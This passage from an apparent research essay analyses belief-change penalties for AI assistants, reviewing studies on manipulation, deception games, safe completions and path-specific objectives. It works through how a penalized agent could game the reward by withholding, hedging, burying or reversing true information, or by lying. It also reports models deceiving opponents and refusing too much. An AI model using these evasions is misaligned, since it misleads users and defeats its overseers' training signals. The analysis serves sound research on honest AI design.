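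Abdulhai and colleagues trained models on about 9,700 pairs of dialogues, using a reward based on belief misalignment. The best model scored 0.11 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model. Its task reward was 0.40, about a quarter lower than the standard version's 0.53, though scores varied widely between dialogues. They conclude that the training did not significantly sacrifice task performance. The penalty may not have caused the drop, because a model that they trained only to maximize task reward, with a different algorithm, also scored 0.40. A model that learned by imitating a filtered set of dialogues kept a task reward of 0.52 and reduced misalignment to 0.25.

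A lower misalignment score doesn't show whether the seller became more honest or said less. If the house has no garage, the seller can say so, or it can stop mentioning garages and leave the buyer with whatever they already assumed. Both score better than a lie, and silence is more likely to bring the buyer to the house. The reward favours the honest statement over silence, whereas a belief-change penalty favours silence. To find out whether the model learned to disclose or to stay silent, a researcher would have to count the unwelcome facts it volunteers.

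### From refusals to partial answers

Developers have much more experience training assistants to avoid harmful answers than penalizing agents for changing people's beliefs. An assistant can avoid harmful answers by refusing, just as a penalized agent can avoid changing beliefs by staying silent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier work, assistants refused too much when training pushed too hard for harmlessness and gave unsafe detail when it pushed too hard for helpfulness. The paper cites two 2022 papers by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic among the early attempts to balance the two goals by mixing separate signals for each.

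OpenAI's models had learned either to comply fully or to refuse, which made their answers depend heavily on wording. In one example from Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI, o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. It gave full instructions when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance."

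In their alternative, safe completion, one grading model scores how helpful the answer is (h) and another scores how well it follows the safety policy (s), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. A dangerous answer gets no reward because s is 0. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because h is low. A general explanation with no operational detail might score 1 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.5. A clear reason for refusing and a useful alternative also raise the helpfulness score.

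To isolate the effect, the researchers trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. Reviewers outside OpenAI then compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model, and found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI's own automated grading of about 9,000 prompts also favoured safe completions. Part of the helpfulness gain in that grading comes from the scoring rule, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and rewards the alternatives that the new training encourages. The outside reviewers' preference is more convincing because they had no such rule.

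These results show that excessive refusal depends on the reward and that changing the reward can reduce it. The training teaches the model to give "high-level, non-operational" guidance instead of refusing when the policy restricts a topic, so its answers are vaguer than they could be. This is hedging by the definition used for the bridge agent. There is a good reason for it when the missing detail would help someone build a weapon, and the model often explains why it is holding back. But a designer who counted only refusals would overestimate how much the withholding had fallen, because the new model leaves some information out of its answers instead of refusing.

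*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that makes the same shift, training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. It proposes a method that makes refusals more constructive without changing what the model refuses. This work penalizes text that breaks a written policy, not belief change as such, so a plain answer about a bridge isn't penalized. A penalty on belief change has no such limit, so an agent could gain by being vague about any subject.

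### How researchers measure belief change

The manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is among the largest attempts to measure what a conversation does to people. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and collected before-and-after ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version, the researchers told the model to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive. The control group's information cards also favoured one side.

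The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it started on the opposite side of 50 from the model's goal and ended on the model's side. They counted it as strengthened if it started at 50 or on the model's side and moved further that way. These measures suit a model with a side to argue for, but they don't record how far a belief moved. If the model is arguing for the side above 50, a move from 49 to 51 is a flip, but a move from 5 to 45 counts as neither. An assistant that simply answers a question has no side, so neither measure would apply to it.

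The researchers also measured behaviour, using small stakes that looked real. Participants could sign a petition, donate part of their bonus, invest a bonus in the fund they had chosen, or exchange it for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

Beliefs and behaviour did not always change together. In finance, both versions of the model flipped more beliefs than the cards did and led more people to invest their bonus. In health, the version told to manipulate flipped more beliefs than the cards did, but neither version had a detectable effect on what people did. Indian participants were more willing than others to commit themselves on health and policy, although their existing beliefs strengthened less. A penalty for changing beliefs would therefore apply to different conversations than a penalty for changing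 actions.

The results also depend on the control group. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as focus group reviews, and this made the model look weaker by comparison. Without instructions to manipulate, the model strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. If a designer used those cards as the baseline for a penalty, the agent would get a smaller penalty in health than in finance for changing a belief by the same amount.

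Counting manipulative language instead of measuring belief change would avoid the need to choose a baseline. On policy questions, 30.3% of the model's messages contained at least one manipulative cue when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't, yet policy beliefs changed about equally in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and disparaging other groups with more. These are correlations within conversations, so a cue may reflect how the person was already responding. For instance, a model may appeal to guilt when someone resists.

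### What prediction error would do to a penalty

A training system must rely on predicted belief changes, because people never read most of the messages it scores. Shen and colleagues tested four language models on nearly this task. Each model received a whole conversation between a person and a chatbot, and the person's initial belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and predicted the person's belief afterwards.

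| Predictor | Correlation with actual change | Average size of error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 14.3 points | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.436 | 16.6 points | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 15.9 points | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.384 | 15.6 points | −0.1 |

The correlations are well above chance, and the best accounts for about 21% of the variance. But people's beliefs moved by only about 15.7 points on average, so predicting no change for anyone would have given an average error of about 15.7 points. GPT-4o improved on that by less than 1.5 points, and two of the others did worse. Giving the models each person's demographics and personality scores made little difference. All four models are now several generations old and newer ones may predict better, although some of the variation probably depends on things about people that transcripts don't contain.

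Random errors of this size can remove most of the penalty for gradual persuasion while leaving most of the penalty for a straightforward correction. Suppose the deviation measure is the absolute difference in probability, and the predictor's error is random with a standard deviation of 0.2, about what GPT-4o achieved. The average penalty is then 0.16λ for a message that changes nothing, 0.18λ for one that moves the user by 0.1, and 0.60λ for one that moves them by 0.6. Compared with saying nothing, the small push adds about 0.02λ instead of 0.10λ, and the plain answer about the bridge adds 0.44λ instead of 0.60λ.

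Errors that depend on wording are worse, because an agent with 50 drafts can pick one whose effect the predictor underestimates. If each draft would move the user by 30 points, and a quarter of the predictor's error variance comes from the wording, the lowest of the 50 predictions would be about 8 points on average.

This kind of error occurred in the recommender experiment. Measured by the users' true preferences, the long-term recommender without a penalty had a sum of 6.33, but the learned user model's estimate was 8.91. For the penalized recommender, the true sum was 16.05 and the estimate was 14.87. The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it understated the harm done by the recommender that shifted users most, so a penalty based on it would have been too small for that recommender.

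Predictions may also be less accurate for helpful conversations than for manipulative ones. In the study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.54, when the chatbot knew about the person and had a harmful aim. All four models did worst, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, when it knew about the person and had an aim that served that person. This evidence is weak, because the size of the errors did not differ significantly between conditions for three of the four models. If the pattern is real, the penalty would be noisiest for advice tailored to someone's needs.

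### How to test for evasion

A direct experiment would train several versions of one assistant that differ only in the penalty weight λ. One version needs a weight of zero and the same amount of training as the rest, since Abdulhai and colleagues' results suggest that training can lower task performance even when it doesn't penalize deception. Another version could be penalized for length instead of belief change. If it leaves out the same facts as the versions penalized for belief change, brevity is the cause of the omissions.

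The facts should be invented and the stakes small, as with the funds in the Google DeepMind study. This protects participants from real harm and lets the researchers control what participants and the assistant know. For example, they can show participants an old notice that makes them fairly sure a fictional bridge is open, and give the assistant a current notice that it is closed. Participants then choose a route and earn a small bonus if they choose correctly.

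The researchers would randomly assign participants to one version of the assistant, to no assistant, or to a plain answer written by a person. Comparison with the no-assistant group shows whether a penalized assistant is better than nothing, and comparison with the plain-answer group shows how much help it could have given. With about 200 people in each group, the study would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in correct choices from 90% to 80%. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% would take nearly 700 per group. Shen and colleagues found that changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so detecting a 5-point difference between two groups would take about 300 people in each.

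Simulated participants are much cheaper than real ones, but they may give different results. When Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations with simulated participants, the model used manipulative cues more often than it did with people. Simulations are useful for choosing which penalty weights to study before a final comparison with real participants.

To identify evasion, the researchers also have to establish what the assistant knows. The notice in its instructions is some evidence, but the assistant may have misread it. They could let the assistant choose a route with no listener present. If it takes the detour and then tells a participant that crossings sometimes shut at this time of year, it has understood the notice. Asking it whether the bridge is closed is a weaker check, because training has shaped its answers to questions.

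Participants would report their beliefs before the conversation, after it, after choosing a route, and again a week later. Each kind of evasion should produce a different pattern across these four reports. Shen and colleagues took their second and last measurement right after the conversation, so their design would miss an assistant that undid its effect later.

| Evasion | Pattern as λ rises | Innocent explanation | Check |
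|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The assistant acts on the fact itself but mentions it to fewer people | A rule against the topic, or a harm in telling | See whether it still tells people who nearly believe the fact already |
| Hedging | It expresses less confidence than its evidence supports | Real uncertainty, brevity or tact | Keep the evidence fixed and vary what the listener believes |
| Ineffective disclosure | Graders find the fact in the text, but fewer participants can report it | A complicated subject or an inattentive reader | Move the same sentence to the top and test again |
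| Offsetting | Beliefs return towards their starting point after the route choice | Forgetting, new evidence or an honest retraction | End some conversations at the choice, and give the assistant no new evidence |

Varying the listener's starting belief is the most informative of these checks. Because the researchers assign that belief at random, it contains no information about the bridge, and an honest assistant has no reason to let it affect whether or how it reports the closure. Under a Kullback–Leibler penalty with λ = 0.5, an agent that can only tell the truth or stay silent is expected to warn a person who gives the closure a probability of 0.2 but not one who gives it 0.1. If the penalty uses the absolute difference instead, the agent is expected to warn both. A failure to warn that appears equally at every starting belief would point to some other cause, such as a rule about the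 topic.

Flattery can also make an assistant's answers depend on what the listener believes. To distinguish flattery from the effect of a penalty on changing beliefs, researchers can include people who are already right. A flattering assistant will tell someone who is 80% sure of the truth that they are certainly correct, while a penalized one has a reason to leave them at 80%. Outside testers can make this comparison on a finished product without knowing whether its developer used a penalty, but they would learn only how it behaves, not why.

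To measure offsetting, the people whose conversations end at the route choice provide a baseline for forgetting. Suppose their average belief in the closure falls from 95 to 88 over the following week, while the average among people who kept talking to the assistant falls from 95 to 35. The assistant's later messages then account for about 53 points of the fall. If the closure notice was correct and the assistant received no new information, it can't have been retracting a mistake.

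Existing benchmarks could add a rougher check that takes less work. *HumanAgencyBench* scores 25 models separately on several behaviours. One of its tests rewards correcting misinformation, another rewards declining to make an important decision for the user, and a third rewards respecting an unusual preference, such as a liking for palindromes, instead of steering the user towards money. A belief-change penalty might raise the scores on the last two tests while lowering the misinformation score. Models already have uneven scores without any known penalty. Anthropic's models, for example, supported users' agency most overall but did worst at leaving unusual preferences alone. One model's scores are therefore weak evidence of a penalty's effect, and it is more useful to compare versions that differ only in λ. *HumanAgencyBench* also found that models' multiple-choice answers didn't match what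 they wrote freely, so a test for evasion should use free text.

The experiment should also measure how well the penalty stops the assistant from misleading people. In a second set of conversations, the assistant would earn a commission when participants choose a particular route, which would let it gain by misleading them. At each λ, the researchers could compare the share of people it misleads with the share it fails to correct. According to the bridge calculations, when misleading people is worth as much as helping them, any λ that stops an assistant from talking someone out of a true belief also stops it from correcting someone equally sure of a false one. If raising λ reduced the share of people misled well before it reduced the share corrected, the penalty would work better in practice than those calculations imply.

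## Changes to the penalty and the evasions that survive them

A designer who wants to keep some protection against manipulation can change what the penalty exempts, what it compares beliefs with, or what other rewards the agent gets. A change counts as removing an evasion if the penalty no longer gives the agent a reason for it, though the agent may still have other reasons, such as a commission on what the user decides.

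### Exempting the message

Armstrong and Levinstein propose an exemption for their low-impact AI, which might otherwise have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. One of their penalties compares the world with the AI to the world without it on a huge list of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. To let the AI send a message O, they include that message on both sides of the comparison:

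R = max |P(V | AI on, O) − P(V | AI off, O)|

Here V is one possible set of values for all the measurements, and the maximum is taken over all such sets. When the AI is off, a separate system sends a random message. The penalty therefore compares the AI with a random system that happened to send the same message.

Suppose the bridge is closed, the user gives this a probability of 0.2, and the sentence "the bridge is closed" raises it to 0.95. The same sentence from the random system would have had the same effect, so the agent incurs no penalty for it. Staying silent, hedging or burying the notice would not reduce the penalty. The agent also gains nothing by casting doubt on the warning afterwards, because the user in the baseline has read the warning too.

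A lie incurs no penalty either. The exemption is meant to block every other route by which the AI could influence the world, and Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that it does not make the message itself safe. Blocking those routes is useful for a powerful system that might also seize resources, but an assistant influences people almost entirely through what it writes, so exempting its messages leaves the penalty with almost nothing to cover.

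They also describe a version that doesn't exempt the message itself. Suppose people want stock market advice from the AI, and they announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. The penalty includes this announcement, instead of the message, on both sides of the comparison, so the world in which the AI's advice made them rich has to resemble one in which a random message happened to do so. If the AI picks one stock out of a thousand and the announcement is that this stock beat all the others, a random pick would have led to the same announcement one time in a thousand. The AI makes a lucky outcome more likely, but the rest of the world has to be much as it would have been if that outcome had happened by luck. The AI's goal must not be to bring about the announcement, since it could do that without making anyone rich.

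In the bridge example, the user could announce that they got across without turning back. When the agent is off, a coin flip determines whether the message is "take the bridge" or "take the detour". On a night when the bridge is closed, the user can make the announcement only if the coin picked the detour. Suppose this bare advice leaves the user 0.6 confident that the bridge is closed. The agent can then give the same advice without a penalty. If it adds that the bridge closed at six, the user's confidence rises to 0.95 and the penalty is 0.35λ, so an agent rewarded for the user's route leaves out the reason. This version restrains manipulation, because a speech that left the user terrified of bridges would also deviate from the baseline. But the agent can still gain by withholding or hedging its reasons, by burying them if a grader wants to see them, and by taking them back later.

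### Penalizing only movement away from the truth

A penalty could apply only when people end up further from the truth. If the bridge is closed, raising the user's belief in the closure from 0.2 to 0.95 carries no penalty, and lowering it to 0.05 carries a penalty of 0.15λ. The agent therefore gains nothing by hedging, burying or reversing a true answer. It can also retract a false warning without a penalty, which it can't do under a stepwise baseline.

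Silence carries no penalty either, so the agent speaks only if something else in its reward favours speaking. If it earns a commission from a café beside the bridge, it has no reason to warn a user who is already heading there.

The penalty also requires a judge with correct information. Abdulhai and colleagues could give their judge the true features of the house because those features were part of the task they had set up. Outside an experiment, someone has to find out whether the bridge is closed before scoring the answer. If the judge relies on yesterday's road report, which lists the bridge as open, a true warning is scored as a move of 0.75 away from the truth. All four evasions then become worthwhile again when the agent has better information than the judge, which is also when people most need its answer.

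An instruction to be truthful would need no judge, but it had mixed results in the same house-selling task. Misalignment fell from 0.48 to 0.33 for one model and rose from 0.67 to 0.75 for another.

Even with a perfect judge, the penalty discourages honest reports when the agent is unsure. Suppose the agent's evidence gives a 0.7 probability that the bridge is closed, and an honest report would raise the user's probability from 0.2 to 0.7. If the bridge is closed, there is no penalty. If it is open, the report has moved the user 0.5 further from the truth, and the penalty is 0.5λ. The expected penalty for the honest report is therefore 0.3 × 0.5λ = 0.15λ, while silence has none. The agent again has a reason to withhold or hedge whenever its evidence is uncertain, which is most of the time.

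The measure Abdulhai and colleagues use avoids this by also giving credit for movement towards the truth. But it uses the absolute distance, which favours exaggeration. With 70% evidence and a user who ends up at belief b, the expected distance from the truth is

0.7(1 − b) + 0.3b = 0.7 − 0.4b

Suppose the penalty is the expected absolute distance between the user's belief and the truth, and the agent thinks a bridge is 70% likely to be closed. The penalty is 0.42 if the user believes the agent's honest report, but only 0.30 if the agent convinces the user that the bridge is certainly closed. If the distance is squared, the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. The problem did not arise in the house-selling experiment, because the seller knew every feature of the house.

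A truth-sensitive measure can also miss a misleading selection of true facts. Suppose a buyer wants a garage, the house has none, and the buyer starts at 0.5 on every feature. The seller truthfully describes a large garden and a new kitchen. The buyer's beliefs about those two features each move 0.5 closer to the truth, but the buyer is so impressed that they raise their probability of a garage to 0.7. The total distance from the truth falls by 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the seller gets a good score despite misleading the buyer about the feature they want. Scoring each feature separately would reveal the false belief about the garage, but would still miss any conclusion not on the list, such as whether the house is worth a visit.

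### Comparing with an honest answer

The baseline could be a user who has heard an ordinary honest answer instead of one who has heard nothing. The table compares the two baselines for a bridge that is closed and a user who initially gives that a probability of 0.2. An honest answer raises the probability to 0.95. The deviation measure is the absolute difference, and the training system reads the user's belief once, at the end.

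| What the agent does | User's final belief in the closure | Penalty, inaction baseline | Penalty, honest-answer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers plainly | 0.95 | 0.75λ | 0 |
| Says nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.75λ |
| Hedges | 0.5 | 0.30λ | 0.45λ |
| Buries the notice | 0.2 | 0 | 0.75λ |
| Warns, then casts doubt | 0.25 | 0.05λ | 0.70λ |
| Says the bridge is open | 0.05 | 0.15λ | 0.90λ |

With the honest-answer baseline, the plain answer has no penalty and every evasion has one. The lie now has the largest penalty, although it had a small one under the inaction baseline because it confirms what the user already thought. Honest uncertainty has no penalty either. If the evidence supports a probability of only 0.7, the honest answer in the baseline also leaves the user at 0.7.

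The honest answer is hard to find. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use a different method but must also choose what to compare outcomes with. They consider it most principled to use the outcome of a "default trustworthy policy". This works if the designer can simulate such a policy well enough, but a designer who already has a trustworthy system that knows the answer could let that system talk to the user instead.

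In practice, the reference would probably be a weaker system, which would give the agent a reason to be no better than the reference. Suppose the reference hasn't seen the closure notice and tells the user that the bridge is open, leaving the user's probability that it is closed at 0.05. Telling the plain truth now incurs a penalty of 0.90λ. An agent rewarded for the user's route does better by hedging, which moves the user to 0.5 for a penalty of 0.45λ. Once λ exceeds about 2.22, the agent does best by repeating the reference's mistake. Silence would also be penalized, because it would leave the user at 0.2 instead of 0.05, so the agent gains by telling a lie that it would not have told under the original penalty.

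The designer can reduce this problem by giving the reference the same documents as the agent. This would help most when the user asks about the relevant information directly. But if the user asks only how long the drive will take, the reference might just answer "twenty minutes", and the agent would still incur a penalty for adding that the bridge is closed.

### Paying for informedness

Another option is to keep the penalty and reward the agent for the user's gain in accuracy, ln(q/p), where p and q are the probabilities the user assigns to the truth before and after the conversation. As the comparison of task rewards showed, this reward removes the benefit of burying an answer but not the benefit of hedging.

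With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the deviation measure and a user who takes the agent's words at face value, the agent's total is

ln(q/p) − λ [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

For the user at 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the agent's net score is highest when q is about 0.77. The gain in accuracy is then 1.35 and the divergence is 0.75, so the agent nets 1.35 − 0.38 = 0.97. Telling the full truth gives a gain and a divergence of 1.61 each, so it nets only 0.80. The agent therefore leaves the user with a 23% doubt that the agent's evidence doesn't support.

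| Penalty weight λ | Where the agent stops | Total if it stops there | Total for the full truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.49 | −1.61 |

The agent says something at every penalty weight, because a very small push brings almost no penalty but a larger reward. But at λ = 2, the user still thinks the bridge is probably open and drives to it.

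The agent has no reason to hedge if users know how it answers and their priors match the real frequencies. Its average gain and the average divergence then both equal the mutual information between its message and the fact. Subtracting λ times the divergence from the gain leaves (1 − λ) times the mutual information, so the agent tells the full truth when λ is below 1 and nothing when λ is above 1.

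The penalty may be unnecessary, since moving someone from 0.9 to 0.1 on a true claim already reduces the agent's payment by 2.20. With no penalty (λ = 0), the agent would tell every user the full truth, unless it had something larger to gain from a lie. But the payment depends only on the user's final belief, so frightening someone into certainty earns as much as showing them the closure notice. If the payment covers every topic, the agent also earns up to 0.693 for each fact on which the user was undecided, so it gains by explaining the bridge's maintenance history to someone in a hurry who doesn't want to hear it. A designer can limit the payment to a list of questions, but the agent would then have a reason to withhold anything that isn't on the list, since telling users about it would still incur the penalty.

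Unlike the absolute distance, the logarithm rewards honest reporting of uncertainty. When the evidence makes a claim 70% likely, the agent's expected payment is highest if the user ends up at 0.7. It falls by 0.32 if the user ends up at 0.95, but only by 0.13 if they end up at 0.45. An agent that can't predict how strongly its words will affect the user therefore has some reason to understate the evidence, even with no penalty.

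*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses the logarithmic score in a training reward and notes that it penalizes a belief that is too narrow far more than one that is too wide. That reward applies to the belief an agent states about its own task, and a simulator can calculate what that belief should be. To measure a listener's beliefs, the training system would have to rely on quizzes or predictions. Shen and colleagues tested language models on making such predictions, and the models did little better than assuming that nobody changes their mind.

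Offsetting also still works if the quiz comes before the penalty reading, but not if both use the same reading, because the agent would then lose part of its reward by reversing the effect.

### Removing the reward that flows through beliefs

Farquhar and colleagues remove the reward that the agent could gain by changing people, rather than penalizing it for changing them. They start from a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the agent's action, its reward and things in the world, with an arrow from each node to whatever it directly affects. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to the reward. In the bridge example, the arrows lead from the agent's message to the user's belief, then to the road the user takes, and then to the reward.

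"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberately changing it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one of its examples. Under a path-specific objective, training calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action, whatever the agent did to it. Everything else responds to the agent's action as usual.

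In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1, because the ice cream has melted by then. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, training calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the short way earns nothing after a push and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way, and its average reward was 1.43.

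If the user's beliefs are delicate, the agent isn't penalized for changing them, so it has no reason to offset its effect on them and avoids no penalty by hedging or burying an answer. But it has no reason to inform the user either. If the default action is silence, training calculates the reward for every message as if the user still gave the closure a probability of 0.2. This imagined user drives to the bridge, so the agent gets a reward of 0 whether it tells the truth, stays silent or lies. If writing a message reduced the reward even slightly, silence would be best. Making an honest answer the default action wouldn't help, because the imagined user would then always take the detour and the agent would get 1 whatever it really said. Only help that bypasses the user's beliefs, such as rerouting the car, would still change the agent's reward.

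Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found both effects in two small games. In one, the agent is strong 90% of the time and chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees this choice decides whether to attack. An ordinary agent learned always to defend, which deceives the opponent when the agent is weak. An agent trained with the path-specific objective learned to retreat when weak. In the other game, the agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to a partner, who bets on the number. The agent gets a reward when the partner bets correctly, but in 10% of rounds it could get a larger one by steering the partner to a wrong number. All of its reward depends on the partner's decision, so an agent trained with the path-specific objective learned nothing.

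A shield worked better. It rejects any policy that deceives the partner and keeps an honest reference policy until it finds a better honest one. A policy counts as deceptive if the agent intentionally causes the partner's decision and the partner acts on a false belief that the agent doesn't share. With the shield, the agent learned to report the number honestly. But the shield has to check every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games, and it needs a safe policy to start from.

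A designer could keep the path-specific objective and treat only some beliefs as delicate. In their recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, so the system can still gain from good service. An assistant could likewise earn reward through the user's beliefs about roads but not through their political opinions. This would be better than a penalty limited to political topics, because the assistant would lose nothing by mentioning that the council had skipped an inspection.

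However, beliefs probably cannot be separated into safe and delicate ones in general, because they depend closely on each other. A warning about the bridge, for example, works only if the user trusts the agent. If trust counts as safe, the agent can gain by flattering the user to win it, but if it counts as delicate, the agent has no reason to earn it, even by being accurate.

An agent can still influence people after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. In the recommender experiment, users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in their preferences with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. A language model that picked up misleading habits from its training text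 could keep them under this objective, since its reward wouldn't depend on whether it misled anyone.

### Penalizing means instead of effects

A designer can also penalize particular ways of influencing people, such as false claims, pressure or hidden persuasion, regardless of how much anyone's beliefs change. A plain, true answer about the bridge then incurs no penalty for any user, including one who was 99% sure that the bridge was open. A judge can apply this penalty mostly by reading the text, so the training system doesn't need a model of what the user believes.

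*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) trains models on a signal of this kind. In its test cases, a company prefers one outcome but owes the customer another, and a judge model marks whether the agent lied. Before training, 49% of the conversations reached the outcome the customer was owed, while 70% would have earned the judge's reward for honesty. Rewarding honesty therefore gave the model more successes to learn from than rewarding the right outcome.

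Penalizing only false claims still lets an agent say nothing or mislead people with true statements. The agent with the café commission can mention that the bridge passed its inspection in March. The penalty can also give an agent a new reason to hedge, because vague statements are harder to prove false. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 10% of plain warnings as lies but never marks "the bridge may be closed" as a lie. With a penalty of 0.5 for each marked lie, the plain warning has an expected penalty of 0.05. If either statement would get the user to take the detour, the agent does better with the vague one.

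Covertness is harder to judge from the text, because it depends on what the person notices. In their review of definitions of manipulation, Carroll and colleagues note that people can be mistaken about how a system works, and that asking them whether it tried to change them may prompt them to say yes. A judge could instead check whether the agent disclosed its aims, but an agent that gains from influencing the user can pass that check by putting the disclosure where the user won't read it, which is another case of ineffective disclosure. Carroll and colleagues also distinguish manipulation from coercion, in which a person is aware of the influence and doesn't agree to it. A penalty on covertness alone wouldn't cover pressure applied openly, so the designer would have to penalize pressure as well.

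### Informed users and requested changes

The baseline could also be what a well-informed user would believe. For recommenders, Carroll and colleagues describe an ideal user who has access to all content and can process it, but they use random recommendations instead because no such user exists. With the ideal baseline, the agent reduces its penalty by informing people, so it no longer gains from any of the four evasions. With a random baseline, it gains from them again, because someone who reads random true facts would hardly ever learn about this bridge, so telling the user about it would count as a deviation.

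The penalty could also exempt changes that the user asked for. Someone who asks whether the bridge is open has agreed to learn the answer, so the agent gains nothing by evading the question. It still has a reason to avoid mentioning anything the user didn't ask about, including dangers the user doesn't know of and its own mistakes. It can also gain by interpreting questions narrowly, or by persuading the user to make a general request to be told anything, after which the penalty no longer restrains it.

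The table lists which evasions each change removes and the main problem it brings.

| Change | Withholding | Hedging | Ineffective disclosure | Offsetting | Main new problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt the message | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Lies in the message are free |
| Include an announced success in the comparison | Remains for reasons | Remains for reasons | Remains for reasons | Remains for reasons | The agent gives advice without explaining it |
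| Penalize only movement away from the truth | Returns if the agent is unsure | Returns if the agent is unsure | Removed if the judge is right | Removed if the judge is right | Someone must know the truth, and selective truths can pass |
| Compare with an honest answer | Removed for questions the reference answers well | Same | Same | Same | The agent may copy the reference's mistakes |
| Pay for informedness and keep the penalty | Removed for the questions that pay | Remains | Removed for the questions that pay | Remains if the payment comes first | Certainty pays, however the agent produces it |
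| Use a path-specific objective | Remains, as nothing rewards speaking | Removed | Removed | Removed | Informing people earns nothing |
| Penalize means | Removed, but silence is free | Remains if the judge makes mistakes | Remains for the agent's own aims | Removed | True statements can still mislead |
| Compare with a well-informed user | Removed in the ideal case | Same | Same | Same | No such user exists to measure |
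| Exempt requested changes | Remains for anything not requested | Same | Same | Same | The agent gains by shaping the request |
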